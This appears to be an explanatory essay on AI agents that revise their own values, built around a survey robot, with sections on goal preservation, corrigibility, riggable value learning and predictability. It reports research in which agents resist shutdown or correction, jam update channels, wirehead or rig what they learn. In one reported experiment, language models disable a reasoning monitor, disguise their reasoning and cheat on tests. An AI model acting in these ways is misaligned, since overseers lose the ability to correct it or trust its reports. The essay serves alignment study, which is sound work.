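In *Free agents*, Campolo leaves the question to the agent's own reasoning. The agent represents the world as a graph, where each point is a possible state and each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another. It adds points and arrows as it explores. An evaluation gives each point a number, and over time the agent tends to move towards points with higher numbers. The designer chooses the initial evaluation, much as evolution gave animals pleasure and pain.

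The agent also has a workspace, which Campolo compares to the mental sketchpad people use to picture an object or add two numbers. Each state of the world comes with a string of bits that holds data about it. The agent can perform mental actions, such as loading part of this string into the workspace, resetting part of the workspace to zero, adding 1 to it, or storing the result in memory. With enough time and memory, combinations of these steps can carry out any computation. Periodically, or when it reaches certain states, the agent stops acting on the world and performs only mental actions for a while. Some sequences of these actions improve its map or its plans, and others change its evaluation.

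At a weight of 4, for example, the robot initially evaluates T at 9 and A+ at 8. The robot stops, loads its records of crabs guarding their wounds and compares them with records of its own responses to damage. It concludes that clipping crabs is bad, lowers T to 7, and sets off for A+. Its old evaluation, its knowledge and its habits of reasoning have produced a new evaluation. Only the basic mental actions and the connection between the workspace and the evaluation have stayed fixed.

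The agent has to learn to reason, partly through reward, by repeating sequences of mental actions that have worked well. Campolo therefore expects the result to depend heavily on the environment. In a world so simple that reasoning brings no advantage, the agent might never learn to reason, and so would keep its designer's evaluation forever.

The toy model doesn't explain why the robot lowers T to 7 rather than 8.5, or why believing that something is bad should change its evaluation at all. Campolo answers the problem of motivation with a story about a robot with fixed rules for action. For fun, its programmers add a rule that if it ever sees yellow, it will believe that yellow is the most important colour. At first this belief has no effect. But the robot also has a mechanism that compares its actions with its beliefs about value. When the mechanism finds a conflict, it makes the robot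 follow the belief the next time the situation arises, and then overwrites the old rule. The robot ends up choosing yellow shoes over red ones. Campolo then turns the robot into a free agent by replacing the silly rule about yellow with reasoning that the robot has learned.

The designer still has to build in the mechanism that makes beliefs about value affect action. Campolo accepts that an agent with this mechanism isn't completely free, but argues that it can form beliefs about value that its designers didn't foresee. He also considers defining beliefs about value as beliefs that change the evaluation, and acknowledges that this may look like assuming the thing in question. The definition at least makes clear what a designer would have to build.

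One reader pointed out that the model cannot represent uncertainty, such as a 50% chance that crabs feel pain, because it gives T a single number. The reader also objected that assigning values to states of the world rather than to acts favours moral theories that judge acts by their results. Campolo replied that the toy model was only indicative, and that an agent could still come to believe that the value of a state depended on the actions that led to it. In his 2025 comment, he wrote that the model described such an agent well from the outside, and that he was working on a follow-up for people who might want to build one.

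Campolo also describes a version in which a person shows a language model its own loss function, the formula that its training minimised, and asks which loss function would produce a more moral model. The person then trains a new model with the suggested loss function, and can repeat the process. If the person and the model count as one agent, each round revises that agent's values. An observer could read each new loss function before training began, which isn't possible when an agent revises its values in a private workspace. But a loss function can be hard to interpret, and the observer may not be able to predict from it what the trained model will do.

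### Whether a fixed revision rule is a fixed goal

Another reader asked how a free agent was any freer than an expected-utility maximiser, except that its changes are harder for us to work out. On this view, the design merely replaces the problem of finding a safe utility function with that of finding a process that will learn one, which many alignment researchers already work on. Any revision rule could also change under a higher rule, but the designer has to stop somewhere, and the highest rule stays fixed.

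Campolo conceded that one could in theory describe the whole process as maximising a single fixed utility function, just as one could describe everything as following the laws of physics. He thought it might still be better to think of such agents as having utility functions that change.

Economists have had a similar argument about people. In 1977, George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that tastes never really change. They attributed heroin addiction to a constant desire for euphoria, which becomes harder to produce with use, and fashion to a constant desire for social distinction. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that these explanations need extra assumptions, which can be as arbitrary as a change of taste. Heroin also affects the brain, so it would be surprising if it left every fundamental preference unchanged. A theorist could likewise say that the robot always wanted to "do what matters",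 but this wouldn't help predict that it would start sparing crabs.

An agent that revises its values also behaves differently from one with a fixed goal. Suppose the robot has heard of pain but doesn't yet care about it, and knows that a night of reflection will set v at 3. It has to choose between T and A+ before nightfall. Dewey's value learner, which judges a history by the values it would find probable at the end, would value T at 5 + w − 3 = 2 + w and choose A+. An agent that uses its present values until they change would value T at 5 + w, so it would choose T and clip the crabs, then regret it by morning.

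Both agents have the same rule for getting from evidence to values. The value learner's goal includes that rule, so its goal is fixed. The rule will change the second agent's goal, but that agent isn't trying to satisfy the rule. Campolo's toy model seems closer to the second agent, because it moves towards states its current evaluation favours. So the objection is right that part of the design is fixed, but that part needn't be a goal.

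Knowing the fixed part may also reveal very little about the robot's values. A free agent's mental actions can be combined into any computation, so a list of them is about as informative as a list of a computer's basic instructions. To predict the robot's values, someone would also need to know what it had learned, including how it had learned to reason.

The difference between revising and fixed-goal agents might still be temporary. *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’* distinguishes two versions of the claim that utility theory is inadequate for real agents. In the weaker version, the theory fails only while an agent is growing up. If that is right, a revising agent eventually becomes a fixed-goal agent. In the stronger version, which one participant defends, agents keep meeting things they have no attitude towards, and the process that formed their values continues throughout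 their lives. The stronger version seems more plausible for an agent that keeps looking for new things to learn.

### Whether knowledge leads to moral conduct

In his 2021 essay, Campolo claimed only that his agent could come to act on moral facts if observing the world can reveal them. Later that year, he conjectured that an AI with enough knowledge of the world could become aligned by reasoning alone, without empathy, social drives or feelings of its own. If reasoning did not align the agent, he thought it would most likely conclude that nothing has value. If many agents with different designs and initial knowledge reached that conclusion, he wrote, we should accept that morality is subjective and specific to humans.

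In 2025, he made the stronger claim that for any conscious agent, there is some knowledge that would make it act morally. His argument covers agents that can feel good or bad and can distinguish their own actions from what happens to them. He uses "acting morally" to mean roughly that an agent takes others' experiences into account with some impartiality, and does so because it has concluded through its own reasoning that they matter.

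Campolo traces the development of an agent that begins by seeking rewards. True beliefs usually help it get them, so it learns to reason well and act on reliable knowledge. It then notices that intense suffering seems more important than other things, and learns that others can suffer too. Campolo asks readers to imagine one button that would save them from great suffering and another that would save a stranger. They would feel no pleasure from pressing the second button and no guilt from not pressing it. He expects many readers to press both, and takes this to suggest that the choice is guided by reasoning rather than a specifically human emotion.

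This is the weakest part of the argument. Readers who press the second button may do so because evolution and upbringing have made them care about strangers. Removing guilt and empathy from the moment of choice doesn't remove the effects they have already had on a person's values. A robot that disliked only damage to itself could understand that the stranger would suffer and still have no reason to press the button.

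Campolo also argues that a rational agent wouldn't remain a nihilist. If nothing matters, the agent loses nothing by acting morally, so even a small chance that suffering matters should settle its choice. But the survey robot values knowledge, so it does have something to lose. If it gives a 1% chance to the view that sparing the crabs is worth three units, the expected value of sparing them is 0.03 units, far less than the one unit it would gain from T. Sparing them would have to be worth more than 100 units to change its choice. Campolo could reply that extreme suffering matters at least that much, or that the robot should also doubt the value of knowledge. Either reply requires the robot to compare different theories of value on a common scale, which is as difficult here as it was for the value learner.

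Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis (2012) is the best-known reason to doubt that intelligence leads to good values. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so an agent could be extremely good at all of these and use them only to make paperclips.

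Campolo finds the thesis hard to refute, but points out that it concerns which agents are possible, not which ones a particular design will produce. Bostrom wrote that the thesis could be true even if anyone who fully understood certain moral facts would be motivated by them, because an agent could be good at planning without understanding those facts. The thesis is therefore compatible with Campolo's hopes for free agents, though it rules out relying on intelligence alone. Campolo's 2025 claim implies that a conscious paperclip maximiser could exist only while it lacked certain knowledge, for example about suffering or the possibility that it was wrong about paperclips.

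People who know moral norms and ignore them are more direct evidence against the 2025 claim. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, mentioned stories of people trying to teach sociopaths to care about others, only for the sociopaths to use the lessons to manipulate people better. Campolo replied, in effect, that such people have far too little of the relevant knowledge. He asked whether the most immoral person imaginable would stay the same after living through the worst experiences humans have ever had for a week.

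They might well change, but that wouldn't show that knowledge caused the change. A week of agony could change someone's fundamental preferences without giving them a reason to change, like the letter about the death. The reply also makes the claim hard to refute, because anyone who still behaves badly may not know enough. Even if the claim is true, a curious agent may never acquire the right knowledge. Campolo acknowledges that an agent whose early rewards came from selfish actions might need more time, experience or outside help to acquire it.

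Campolo proposes testing his view by seeing whether an AI without built-in moral directives begins to act morally after learning enough about the world. If one did, that would support his view, and if many different AIs never did, that would count against it. He thinks some AIs that aren't conscious could also come to act morally this way, though he hasn't worked out which properties they would need. He regards language models before fine-tuning as an example of systems that don't become moral just by learning more. A system trained on human writing would also be a poor test, because it could repeat the moral views in its training data without working them out for itself.

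### How much the starting point matters

Byrnes told Campolo that he considered the initial evaluation "extremely central". He also said he suspected that Campolo was uninterested in it because Campolo expected agents to end up with similar values wherever they started. Byrnes doubts this. He thinks humans tend to agree on values partly because they have so much in common, and that an AI needn't share any of it.

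Campolo had cited moral progress as evidence that values aren't arbitrary, following the philosopher Michael Huemer's argument that history trends towards recognising people as equals and opposing needless violence. Byrnes replied that people in a world of growing oppression could also write about moral progress, describing it as growing loyalty to family or country. Campolo answered that many ethicists in such a world might disagree, and that one can't plausibly call every trend progress. Another reader suggested that values could have converged because one culture spread, as jeans and Coca-Cola did, and recalled the legend of the Septuagint, the Greek translation of the Hebrew Bible, in which some seventy scholars worked in isolation. Agreement is much stronger evidence of a common truth when people reach it independently.

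Campolo doesn't think moral beliefs depend only on instincts. For example, some people worry about the suffering of wild snakes and insects, although these animals often disgust them. Their concern may have started with empathy, but he thinks that reasoning extended it and that some of it would remain if they lost their empathy. This is a good example of reasoning extending a value beyond instinct, but it doesn't show that reasoning could have produced the value without some initial empathy.

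In reply to Byrnes's main point, Campolo said he expected some convergence but didn't know how much, or from which starting points. The initial evaluation would interest him less if experiments found more convergence. In the meantime, he thought the flawed moral scores that language models already give sentences might be a useful starting point. The experiments would provide independent evidence only if they varied the agents' initial evaluations and kept the agents from learning values from one another.

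In the crab example, the values a robot develops could depend heavily on its starting point. A robot that initially gives low numbers to states in which it is damaged already treats one kind of harm as bad, and might extend this to the crabs when it sees them guard their wounds. A robot that starts out valuing only knowledge could make the same observations, reason equally well, and record that crabs feel pain without treating that pain as bad.

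## Whether the agent would protect its values or let them change

A revision rule can change an agent's values only if the agent lets it run. Suppose the survey robot doesn't yet care about crabs but knows that reflecting overnight would lead it to spare them. By its present values, reflecting would only mean collecting less data, so it may prefer not to reflect.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. An agent does what it expects to serve its goal, and it will usually achieve more of that goal if it keeps pursuing it. Almost any goal therefore gives an agent a reason for goal preservation, which means acting to stop anyone, including itself, from changing its current goal.

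Suppose the research station offers the robot a lesson that would lower its weight on an intact reef to 1. After the lesson, the robot would choose B (six units of knowledge and a damaged reef) over A+ (four units and an intact reef). If the robot has a single weight of 5 today, it values A+ at 9 and B at 6, so the lesson would lead to an outcome it now values 3 less. It would refuse the lesson, and would give up almost three units of knowledge to avoid it. A good argument for the lower weight would not change its decision, because the robot judges the results by the weight it has now.

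Omohundro allowed for exceptional systems that want to change their goals. This can happen when others respond to what an agent wants. Suppose a poacher threatens to dynamite the reef unless the robot, which has finished its survey with A+, hands over three units of data. The robot keeps 6 units if it gives in and 4 if it refuses, so it gives in. If it could visibly change itself into a robot that never gives in, the poacher would have no reason to threaten it, and it would keep all 9.

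### Three ways of valuing the future

Omohundro's argument assumes that the agent foresees how a change will affect its behaviour and judges the result by its present goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out what happens without those assumptions. At each step, their agent chooses an action and can also choose the utility function it will have at the next step. It adds up the utility it expects at every future step, giving later steps less weight.

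They define three agents that calculate this sum differently. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function and assumes that it will keep choosing as it does now, even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function but predicts that it will choose differently after modifying itself.

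Here is how each would score the robot's options if its weight today is 5. The last column is a change that makes the robot rate every outcome at 100, after which it no longer cares where it goes and happens to end up with B:

| Agent | No change | Lesson that lowers the weight to 1 | Rating everything at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 9 | 6 | 100 |
| Ignorant | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Realistic | 9 | 6 | 6 |

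Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem about each agent. They showed that an optimal choice for the hedonistic agent is to give itself a utility function that assigns the maximum value to everything. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it submit a command instead of a move. The command sets its utility to the maximum forever. At worst, such an agent would then care only about surviving to keep receiving that utility, and people might find it hard to stop.

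The ignorant agent sees no difference between changing itself and staying the same, so it may damage its own goals by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal. Any later version it chooses to become will act as well as the original would have, judged by the original utility function. In the chess example, it wouldn't submit the command, because its future self would have no reason to win. It might still tamper with the program that reports the score, since the theorem covers changes to the agent's goal but not to its evidence.

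*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had earlier proved a similar result for an agent that changes itself only when it expects a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues dropped that requirement. Their realistic agent can break ties in any way and will still make only harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. But they assume the agent knows what each modification would do and the world doesn't respond to its modifications, which rules out cases like the poacher.

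It isn't always good for an agent to keep its goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers if they try to correct a mistake in its utility function. It may also remove its own tendency to explore, if exploring lowers its expected utility. A realistic agent that learns values by replacing its utility function as it goes along will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. A realistic robot would therefore skip the night of reflection about crabs, while an ignorant one would go ahead with it.

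### An offer to stop thinking

Agents that protect their goals may still give up their ability to act. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) gave agents modelled on AIXI the power to rewrite their own code, and devised a test called the Simpleton Gambit. The test offers an agent more reward than it could get any other way, but only if it makes itself unable to do anything except some default action. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, a utility maximiser would accept, and would end up with very little if it was wrong about the offer.

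One of the agents that Orseau and Ring compared seeks knowledge rather than reward, so an offer to turn it into a simpleton would have to promise information. Under the formulas for entropy and information gain, it should accept if it expects to learn more as a simpleton than by exploring. The offer might include a telescope that streams data the agent could never collect itself. But the formulas score the history of observations by what an ideal reasoner could learn from it, regardless of whether the agent can still think. A simpleton that stared at the telescope's data forever could therefore score very highly without understanding any of it.

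In these cases the agent decides whether to change. In a companion paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's program too, so the agent can die.

### What gaps change

The robot that accepts every weight from 1 to 5 has less reason to refuse the station's lesson. Suppose it is on course for A+, and the lesson would leave it with a weight of 1 and send it to B. B is worse than A+ by 3 at a weight of 5 but better by 1 at a weight of 1, so the robot doesn't rank the two futures. It may accept or refuse the lesson, and its choice rule decides which. Under Bewley's inertia assumption, it refuses a lesson that it would have to change its plans to take, but takes one that is already on its schedule. If it tosses a fair coin, it accepts half the time.

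The robot would resist a lesson that led it to choose A over A+, because it would lose a unit of knowledge and gain nothing, whatever the weight. It would also resist a lesson that lowered its weight to 0.5, because it would then prefer 4.8 units and a damaged reef to A+, a choice that is worse at every weight it accepts today. But if a lesson leaves it with any single weight from 1 to 5, its later choices will be best at that weight, so no alternative will be better across the whole range. Gaps in its preferences therefore leave room for refinement, which makes existing values more precise, but they don't make the robot more willing to have its existing preferences overturned.

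Gaps in the robot's preferences also don't stop it from resisting refinement. If it gives up half a unit of knowledge to avoid the lesson, it ends up with 3.5 units and an intact reef, an outcome that is also unranked against B. It could give up almost three units this way without acting against its preferences. Thornley's shutdown design needs a further condition, Neutrality, for much the same reason. A designer could instead give the robot a choice rule that accepts every lesson from the station unless refusing is better at every weight. For a single choice, that rule never goes against the robot's preferences, whereas a robot with a single weight of 5 would act against its preferences if a rule made it accept the lesson.

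Over a series of choices, the timing of the lesson matters. Suppose the robot has two reefs to survey. In the south it takes A rather than B, giving up three units to save the reef. It then accepts the lesson, and in the north it takes B rather than A+. It ends with nine units and one intact reef, but taking B in the south and A+ in the north would have given it ten units and one intact reef. A robot that follows Petersen's rule avoids such combinations, so once it has saved the southern reef it has a reason to refuse the lesson. Trammelling can therefore affect which lessons an agent accepts as well as which options it takes.

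### Steering the lesson

Dewey's value learner doesn't have the realistic agent's reason to resist changes to its values, because it judges each future by the values it would find probable at the end. But if it can influence which values it will find probable, it may try to steer towards ones that are easy to satisfy.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, imagines an agent that gives even odds to two views, one on which only cakes have value and one on which only deaths do. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it already knows its programmer would say cake if asked. If it asks, it will bake one cake, for a value of 1. If it doesn't, the odds stay even and it will cause three deaths, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it chooses not to ask.

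The agent can predict how its values would change but hasn't changed them. Armstrong's remedy, "conservation of expected ethics", is that no action should change the probability the agent expects to end up giving to any set of values. This resembles London and Mohseni's reflection condition, but it isn't enough. Suppose the agent thinks cake and death are equally likely to be right. It can provide three of one or one of the other, and will learn which is easier before it acts. If it asks which is right, a reliable source will name the harder one. Asking leaves the expected odds even but lowers the agent's expected value from 1.5 to 1. The condition therefore has to hold given any fact the agent might learn, and Armstrong wasn't sure how to build an agent that satisfies it.

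Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turned these problems into two definitions. A learning process is riggable if the agent's actions can change the average of the reward functions it expects to learn. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine what the agent should learn, and the agent can only discover them:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

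Here R is a reward function, h is everything the agent has done and seen, and the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The agent's actions can help it find out which environment it is in but can't affect which reward function goes with that environment, so a process of this kind is never riggable.

Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child whose career goal, banker or doctor, is set by the first parent it asks. The child scores 10 for becoming a banker if that is its goal, but only 1 for becoming a doctor if that is its goal. If the parents are sure to agree, the learning process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose its goal by choosing which parent to ask. It will ask its mother even if that lowers its score by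 1 under both goals, since 9 is still more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues proved that the best policy in an unriggable process never gives up reward under every goal in this way.

An unriggable process can still be influenceable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, asking a different parent may change the answer but not the odds. Such influence can still be harmful. In another of their examples, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide which colour it plays and which side it wants to win. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to want its opponent to win, and it does so because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The process is still unriggable, because the chance of wanting white to win is one half either way.

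Armstrong and colleagues also tested a simulated agent in a small grid with both parents, some money and a stethoscope. Each step lowered its score by 0.1, and the father was closer than the mother. They treated the mother's answer as correct. A second, "counterfactual" agent aimed at whatever the mother would say if it went straight to her.

| Parents' answers | Standard agent's own estimate | Its true score | Counterfactual agent |
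|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Sure to agree, answer unknown | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent travels to ask a question whose answer it already knows. In the second, it knows that either parent would say "doctor", but until it asks, it gives the banker's goal half the weight in its own goals, so it takes the money and never asks. When the parents' answers are independent, it asks its father because he is closer, and is wrong whenever its parents disagree.

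The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent is told to follow the instructions that someone will put in an envelope in an hour. The agent could write those instructions itself. If it must instead follow the instructions the person would have written if the agent had never been switched on, writing its own achieves nothing. But the designers have to decide in advance what counts as the right answer. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable.

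Campolo's agent revises its values through its own reasoning, so it has many opportunities to steer them. The robot could never load its records of crabs guarding their wounds into its workspace, or it could look only for evidence that crabs feel nothing. Whether this counts as influencing the revision process depends on metaethics. If epistemic naturalism is true and the robot's reasoning reliably tracks moral facts, those facts determine what it should learn, and its revision is uninfluenceable. If the result instead depends on what the robot studies and in what order, it can influence its values by choosing what to think about.

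### Compensating the agent for the change

In the same 2015 paper, Armstrong proposes making an agent indifferent to changes in its values. When the agent moves from utility function u to v, it also receives a fixed adjustment:

New score = v − E(v if the change happens) + E(u if it doesn't)

Suppose the robot's weight is about to fall from 5 to 1. After the change it expects to choose B, worth 6 at the new weight. Without the change it would have chosen A+, worth 9 at the old weight. B therefore scores 6 − 6 + 9 = 9, the same as the robot would have got without the change. Both expectations make sense only if the change has some chance of failing, so Armstrong sends the signal through a random process that almost always lets it through. He proves that the agent pursues u until the change and v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking the change or bringing it about.

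He had first applied the idea to off switches, by making the agent value being shut down as much as carrying on. He thought this was safer than making the agent believe that nobody would ever press the switch, because a false belief in a very intelligent system could have unpredictable effects.

An indifferent agent acts as though its values will never change, which can be very wasteful. Suppose the robot can collect one unit of knowledge today or two tomorrow, and knows that tonight's update will make it stop caring about knowledge. It waits for the two units, but by tomorrow it no longer wants them. It will also sacrifice anything it is about to value for a slight gain today. For example, if it were going to start caring about crabs tomorrow, it might clip every crab on the reef tonight for a little more data.

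The indifferent agent also has no reason to look after the system that delivers its updates. It might take that system apart if it needed the materials, or build helper robots that don't accept updates. Armstrong suggests adding a desire to learn values. This would make the agent less indifferent, but designers could at least calculate the effects.

### Rewriting the goal to accept updates

A more recent proposal rewards the agent for accepting changes without making it worse at its job. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal corrigible if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates that arrive through designated channels. The method gives the agent a free way to refuse each update, then scores every action as though the agent had used it:

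R(s, a) = Q(s, a, refusing updates) + δ if the agent accepts updates

Q is the total reward the agent expects under its original goal if it takes action a in situation s and refuses updates, and δ is a small bonus. The agent receives this score as soon as it chooses the action, and cares only about its next score. Because Q includes long-term consequences, the agent can still act on good long-term plans without wanting to be around to carry them out.

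Suppose the robot has a weight of 5 and is heading for A+. There is a 50% chance that the station will send an update that would make it choose B. The robot can accept the update, refuse it at no cost, or lose half a unit of knowledge jamming its radio so that the update never arrives. With a bonus of 0.1, the scores are:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on, refuse any update | 9 | 9 |
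| Carry on, accept any update | 7.5 | 9.1 |
| Jam the radio, refuse any update | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Jam the radio, accept any update | 8.5 | 8.6 |

Under the original goal, the robot refuses the update, and would jam the radio if it couldn't refuse, whereas under the transformed goal it carries on and accepts the update. Hudson proves that the method makes a goal corrigible if the original goal doesn't place value on the agent having a particular goal. The agent also performs as well as before until someone requests an update, provided that an action has the same results whatever the agent's goal is. Jamming has to leave the agent worse off, though, or it would have no reason to leave the radio alone. A further version penalises the agent for creating other agents that aren't corrigible, but it requires a known list of the actions that would create them.

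In Hudson's first experiment, an agent had to pass tiles that could send shutdown signals, some through a designated channel and others outside it. It was supposed to disable only the signals outside that channel. The transformed goal usually produced this behaviour, while ordinary training, extra rewards for updates and hard-coded acceptance almost never did. In a second experiment, the agent picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update. The transformed goal again came closest to the intended behaviour, but a large reward for updates did about as well.

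Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. That rate fell to 1% when they were told that their goal was the transformed version of passing the tests, and their attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to almost zero. They still cheated on 92% of the tasks, because the transformation doesn't improve the original goal.

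Hudson's result is weaker evidence than the gridworlds, because Hudson described the goal in a prompt and didn't train the models on it. None of the three setups simply told the models to allow shutdown. When Schlatter and colleagues gave that instruction, it nearly eliminated resistance in two of the three most resistant models they tested. The drop Hudson found may therefore reflect obedience to a clear instruction as much as anything specific to the transformation.

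The method should also work when the robot's preferences have gaps. A designer could transform the utility function for each of the robot's weights, so that accepting updates beats refusing them by δ at every weight, whichever route the robot takes. The robot would still have no preference between A+ and B. But calculating Q requires predicting the robot's later choices, so the designer would have to specify its choice rule first.

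Hudson's agent also fits Campolo's design poorly because it accepts changes that other people send but has no incentive to modify its own goal deliberately. Campolo wanted an agent that would look for better values without waiting for someone to supply them.

### Whether curiosity would protect itself

A realistic agent that seeks only information would protect its curiosity, because an incurious version of itself would learn less. This reason weakens as the agent has less left to learn, and once it has nothing left to learn, it is indifferent to whether it stays curious.

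Being hard to fool with false evidence wouldn't protect such an agent against a change of goal. A hedonistic knowledge-seeker could rewrite its utility function to count staring at a blank wall as perfect knowledge, without deceiving itself about the wall.

Campolo's starting preference for knowledge is easier to give up because it applies only when all else is equal. His agent would resist a lesson that made it less curious and changed nothing else. But suppose a lesson would lead the robot to take two units and an intact reef instead of B. The robot would get four fewer units but save a reef. Its weights from 1 to 5 don't rank that trade, so it could accept the lesson even though it would learn much less.

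A new concept is harder for the agent to accept. Reflecting on crabs would lead the robot to choose A+ over T, the route on which it clips crabs for an extra unit of knowledge. If the robot doesn't care about pain yet, T is better at every weight it puts on the reef. A realistic robot that could predict this choice would therefore refuse to reflect, even though its preferences about reefs are incomplete. It would be free to reflect only if the range of weights it already accepted for pain extended above 1.

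The agent might still be able to reflect if it couldn't predict the result. Campolo's toy model seems closest to the ignorant agent, since it plans over a map of the world that needn't include its own future values. A robot that has never thought about pain can't predict how much it will come to care about pain, so its first discoveries of this kind may change its goals even if it wants to protect them. But a knowledge-seeking agent is likely to study itself eventually. It could then learn that reflection tends to make it give up data, which would give it a reason to stop reflecting.

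Whether the agent would act on that reason depends on what Campolo meant when he wrote that it regards its preferences as an ongoing problem. If he meant only that a mechanism revises its values, a realistic agent might switch the mechanism off. If the agent also values getting its preferences right more than the data it would lose, it would keep reflecting and would resist anyone who tried to make it dogmatic. By preserving that goal, it would keep its other values open to revision. But the designer would have to build in that concern from the start, or hope that the agent acquired it before understanding what reflection would do to its other goals.

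## Predicting what the agent will do

An observer who knows an agent's fixed utility function can predict its choice from any menu of options, except when options tie. Suppose the survey robot has a permanent weight of 5 on an intact reef. It will take A+ (four units of knowledge and an intact reef) if it can, A (three units and an intact reef) if A+ isn't available, and B (six units and a damaged reef) only if neither is available. The observer can use the same weight to predict the robot's choices at reefs it has never visited.

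New facts can change these forecasts only by changing the robot's beliefs, as the sonar echo did. The observer needs to know which options the robot has turned down, or which route it was already on, only if they affect what the robot can still reach.

### Any behaviour maximises something

These forecasts work because the utility function covers only knowledge and coral. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can cover whole histories. For a robot that only twitches, a theorist can write a function that awards one point for every step at which the robot does what its program makes it do, and no points otherwise. The robot then earns the highest possible score, so it counts as a perfect expected-utility maximiser. This function covers every situation the robot could meet, unlike one written after the robot has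 finished acting. But the theorist has to know what the robot would do in each situation before writing the function, so the function can't help predict the robot's behaviour.

Shah was criticising the view that money pumps and similar arguments show that advanced AI will be goal-directed, meaning that it will consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that these arguments do imply some pressure towards goal-directedness. The twitching robot supports Shah on what the arguments can prove by themselves, because it never loses anything by its own standard. We need some further reason to expect an agent to care about outcomes, such as developers training it by grading its results.

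*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* shows that coherence constrains what an agent does if the agent values only the final state and gets no reward at earlier steps. Without this restriction, a theorist could choose the earlier rewards freely, and every policy would be optimal for some set of rewards, because a large enough reward for each action the agent takes would outweigh everything that comes later.

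Some restrictions fall between these two extremes. Suppose the robot passes ten reefs and can either cross or go round each one, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 histories. If its preferences meet only von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, each history needs its own number, and what the robot does at the tenth reef could depend in any way on what it did at the first nine. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) adds conditions that link the histories. The mildest is memorylessness, which requires an agent to ignore its past when it compares futures. Each route past each reef then needs only two numbers, a reward and a factor that scales the value of everything afterwards, which makes 40 in all. A stronger condition removes the scaling and leaves 20 rewards for the agent to add up, as in standard reinforcement learning. Under the strongest condition,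 only the starting and final states matter.

An observer who measured the 20 rewards could use them to rank all 1,024 histories. This shortcut is harder to use on a robot that has gaps in its preferences and follows Thornley's rule, because what it will accept at the tenth reef depends on what it has already turned down. The observer could treat the robot's memory of past offers as part of its current situation, but would then need access to that memory.

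### The same menu for each design

Suppose the robot can choose between A, A+ and B. The forecast depends on its design and on what the observer knows:

| Design | What the observer knows | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One permanent weight | The weight is 5 | A+ |
| Permanent gaps | The weights run from 1 to 5 | Not A |
| Permanent gaps | The weights, and that the robot tosses a fair coin | A+ 50%, B 50% |
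| Permanent gaps | The weights, and that the robot follows Thornley's rule and has turned down 4.5 units with an intact reef | B |
| One weight, open to revision | The weight is 5, and study has a 30% chance of lowering it to 1 | A+ 70%, B 30% |
| Gaps and revision | The weights run from 1 to 5, and study is equally likely to leave 4 to 5 or 1 to 1.5 | A+ 50%, B 50% |

In the fourth row, the rule bars both A and A+ because each is worse than the option the robot already turned down. The last two rows show the robot's choice after it has studied. In the last row, it chooses A+ with the higher range of weights and B with the lower range.

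The coin-tossing robot and the one that revises its weights have the same odds for a single choice but not for a series. Suppose each faces this menu at ten reefs, and the coin-tossing robot treats each reef separately. It has a 0.2% chance of making the same choice at all ten. The other robot is certain to do so if it studies before the first reef and doesn't change its values again. An observer who sees it choose once can then predict its other nine choices, whereas seeing one choice by the coin-tossing robot doesn't help predict the rest.

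An observer who knows the revising robot's revision rule could also make better predictions by reading what the robot reads. They can then work out its new weights and predict even the first choice. Without the rule, they could read every page and still not know whether the robot will come to value reefs more or less.

### What stays predictable

None of these robots takes A, because A is worse than A+ in one respect the robot cares about and better in none. In the terms of *There are no coherence theorems*, A+ dominates A. An observer can therefore rule out A without knowing the robot's weight, its choice rule or its history. This holds even if the robot revises its goals, as long as it still values knowledge and the two options differ in nothing else it might come to care about. If the robot had to clip crabs to get the extra unit in A+, the forecast could fail once it started to care about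 pain.

Campolo's agent should also be easier to predict early on, when it has few values that could compete with its drive for knowledge. If two safe routes differ only in how much it would learn, it will take the more informative one. But the agent also has the most to learn at this stage, so forecasts based on its early behaviour may go out of date quickly.

If the agent meets the reflection condition, it can't expect its values to move in any particular direction. An observer who shares its expectations can therefore use its current weight to forecast its average later weight, but its current choice may still be a poor forecast of its later choice. For example, a robot with a single weight of 3 prefers A+, which is worth 7, to B, which is worth 6. Suppose study is equally likely to leave its weight at 1.5 or 4.5. The average is still 3, but the robot has a 50% chance of choosing B after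 the study.

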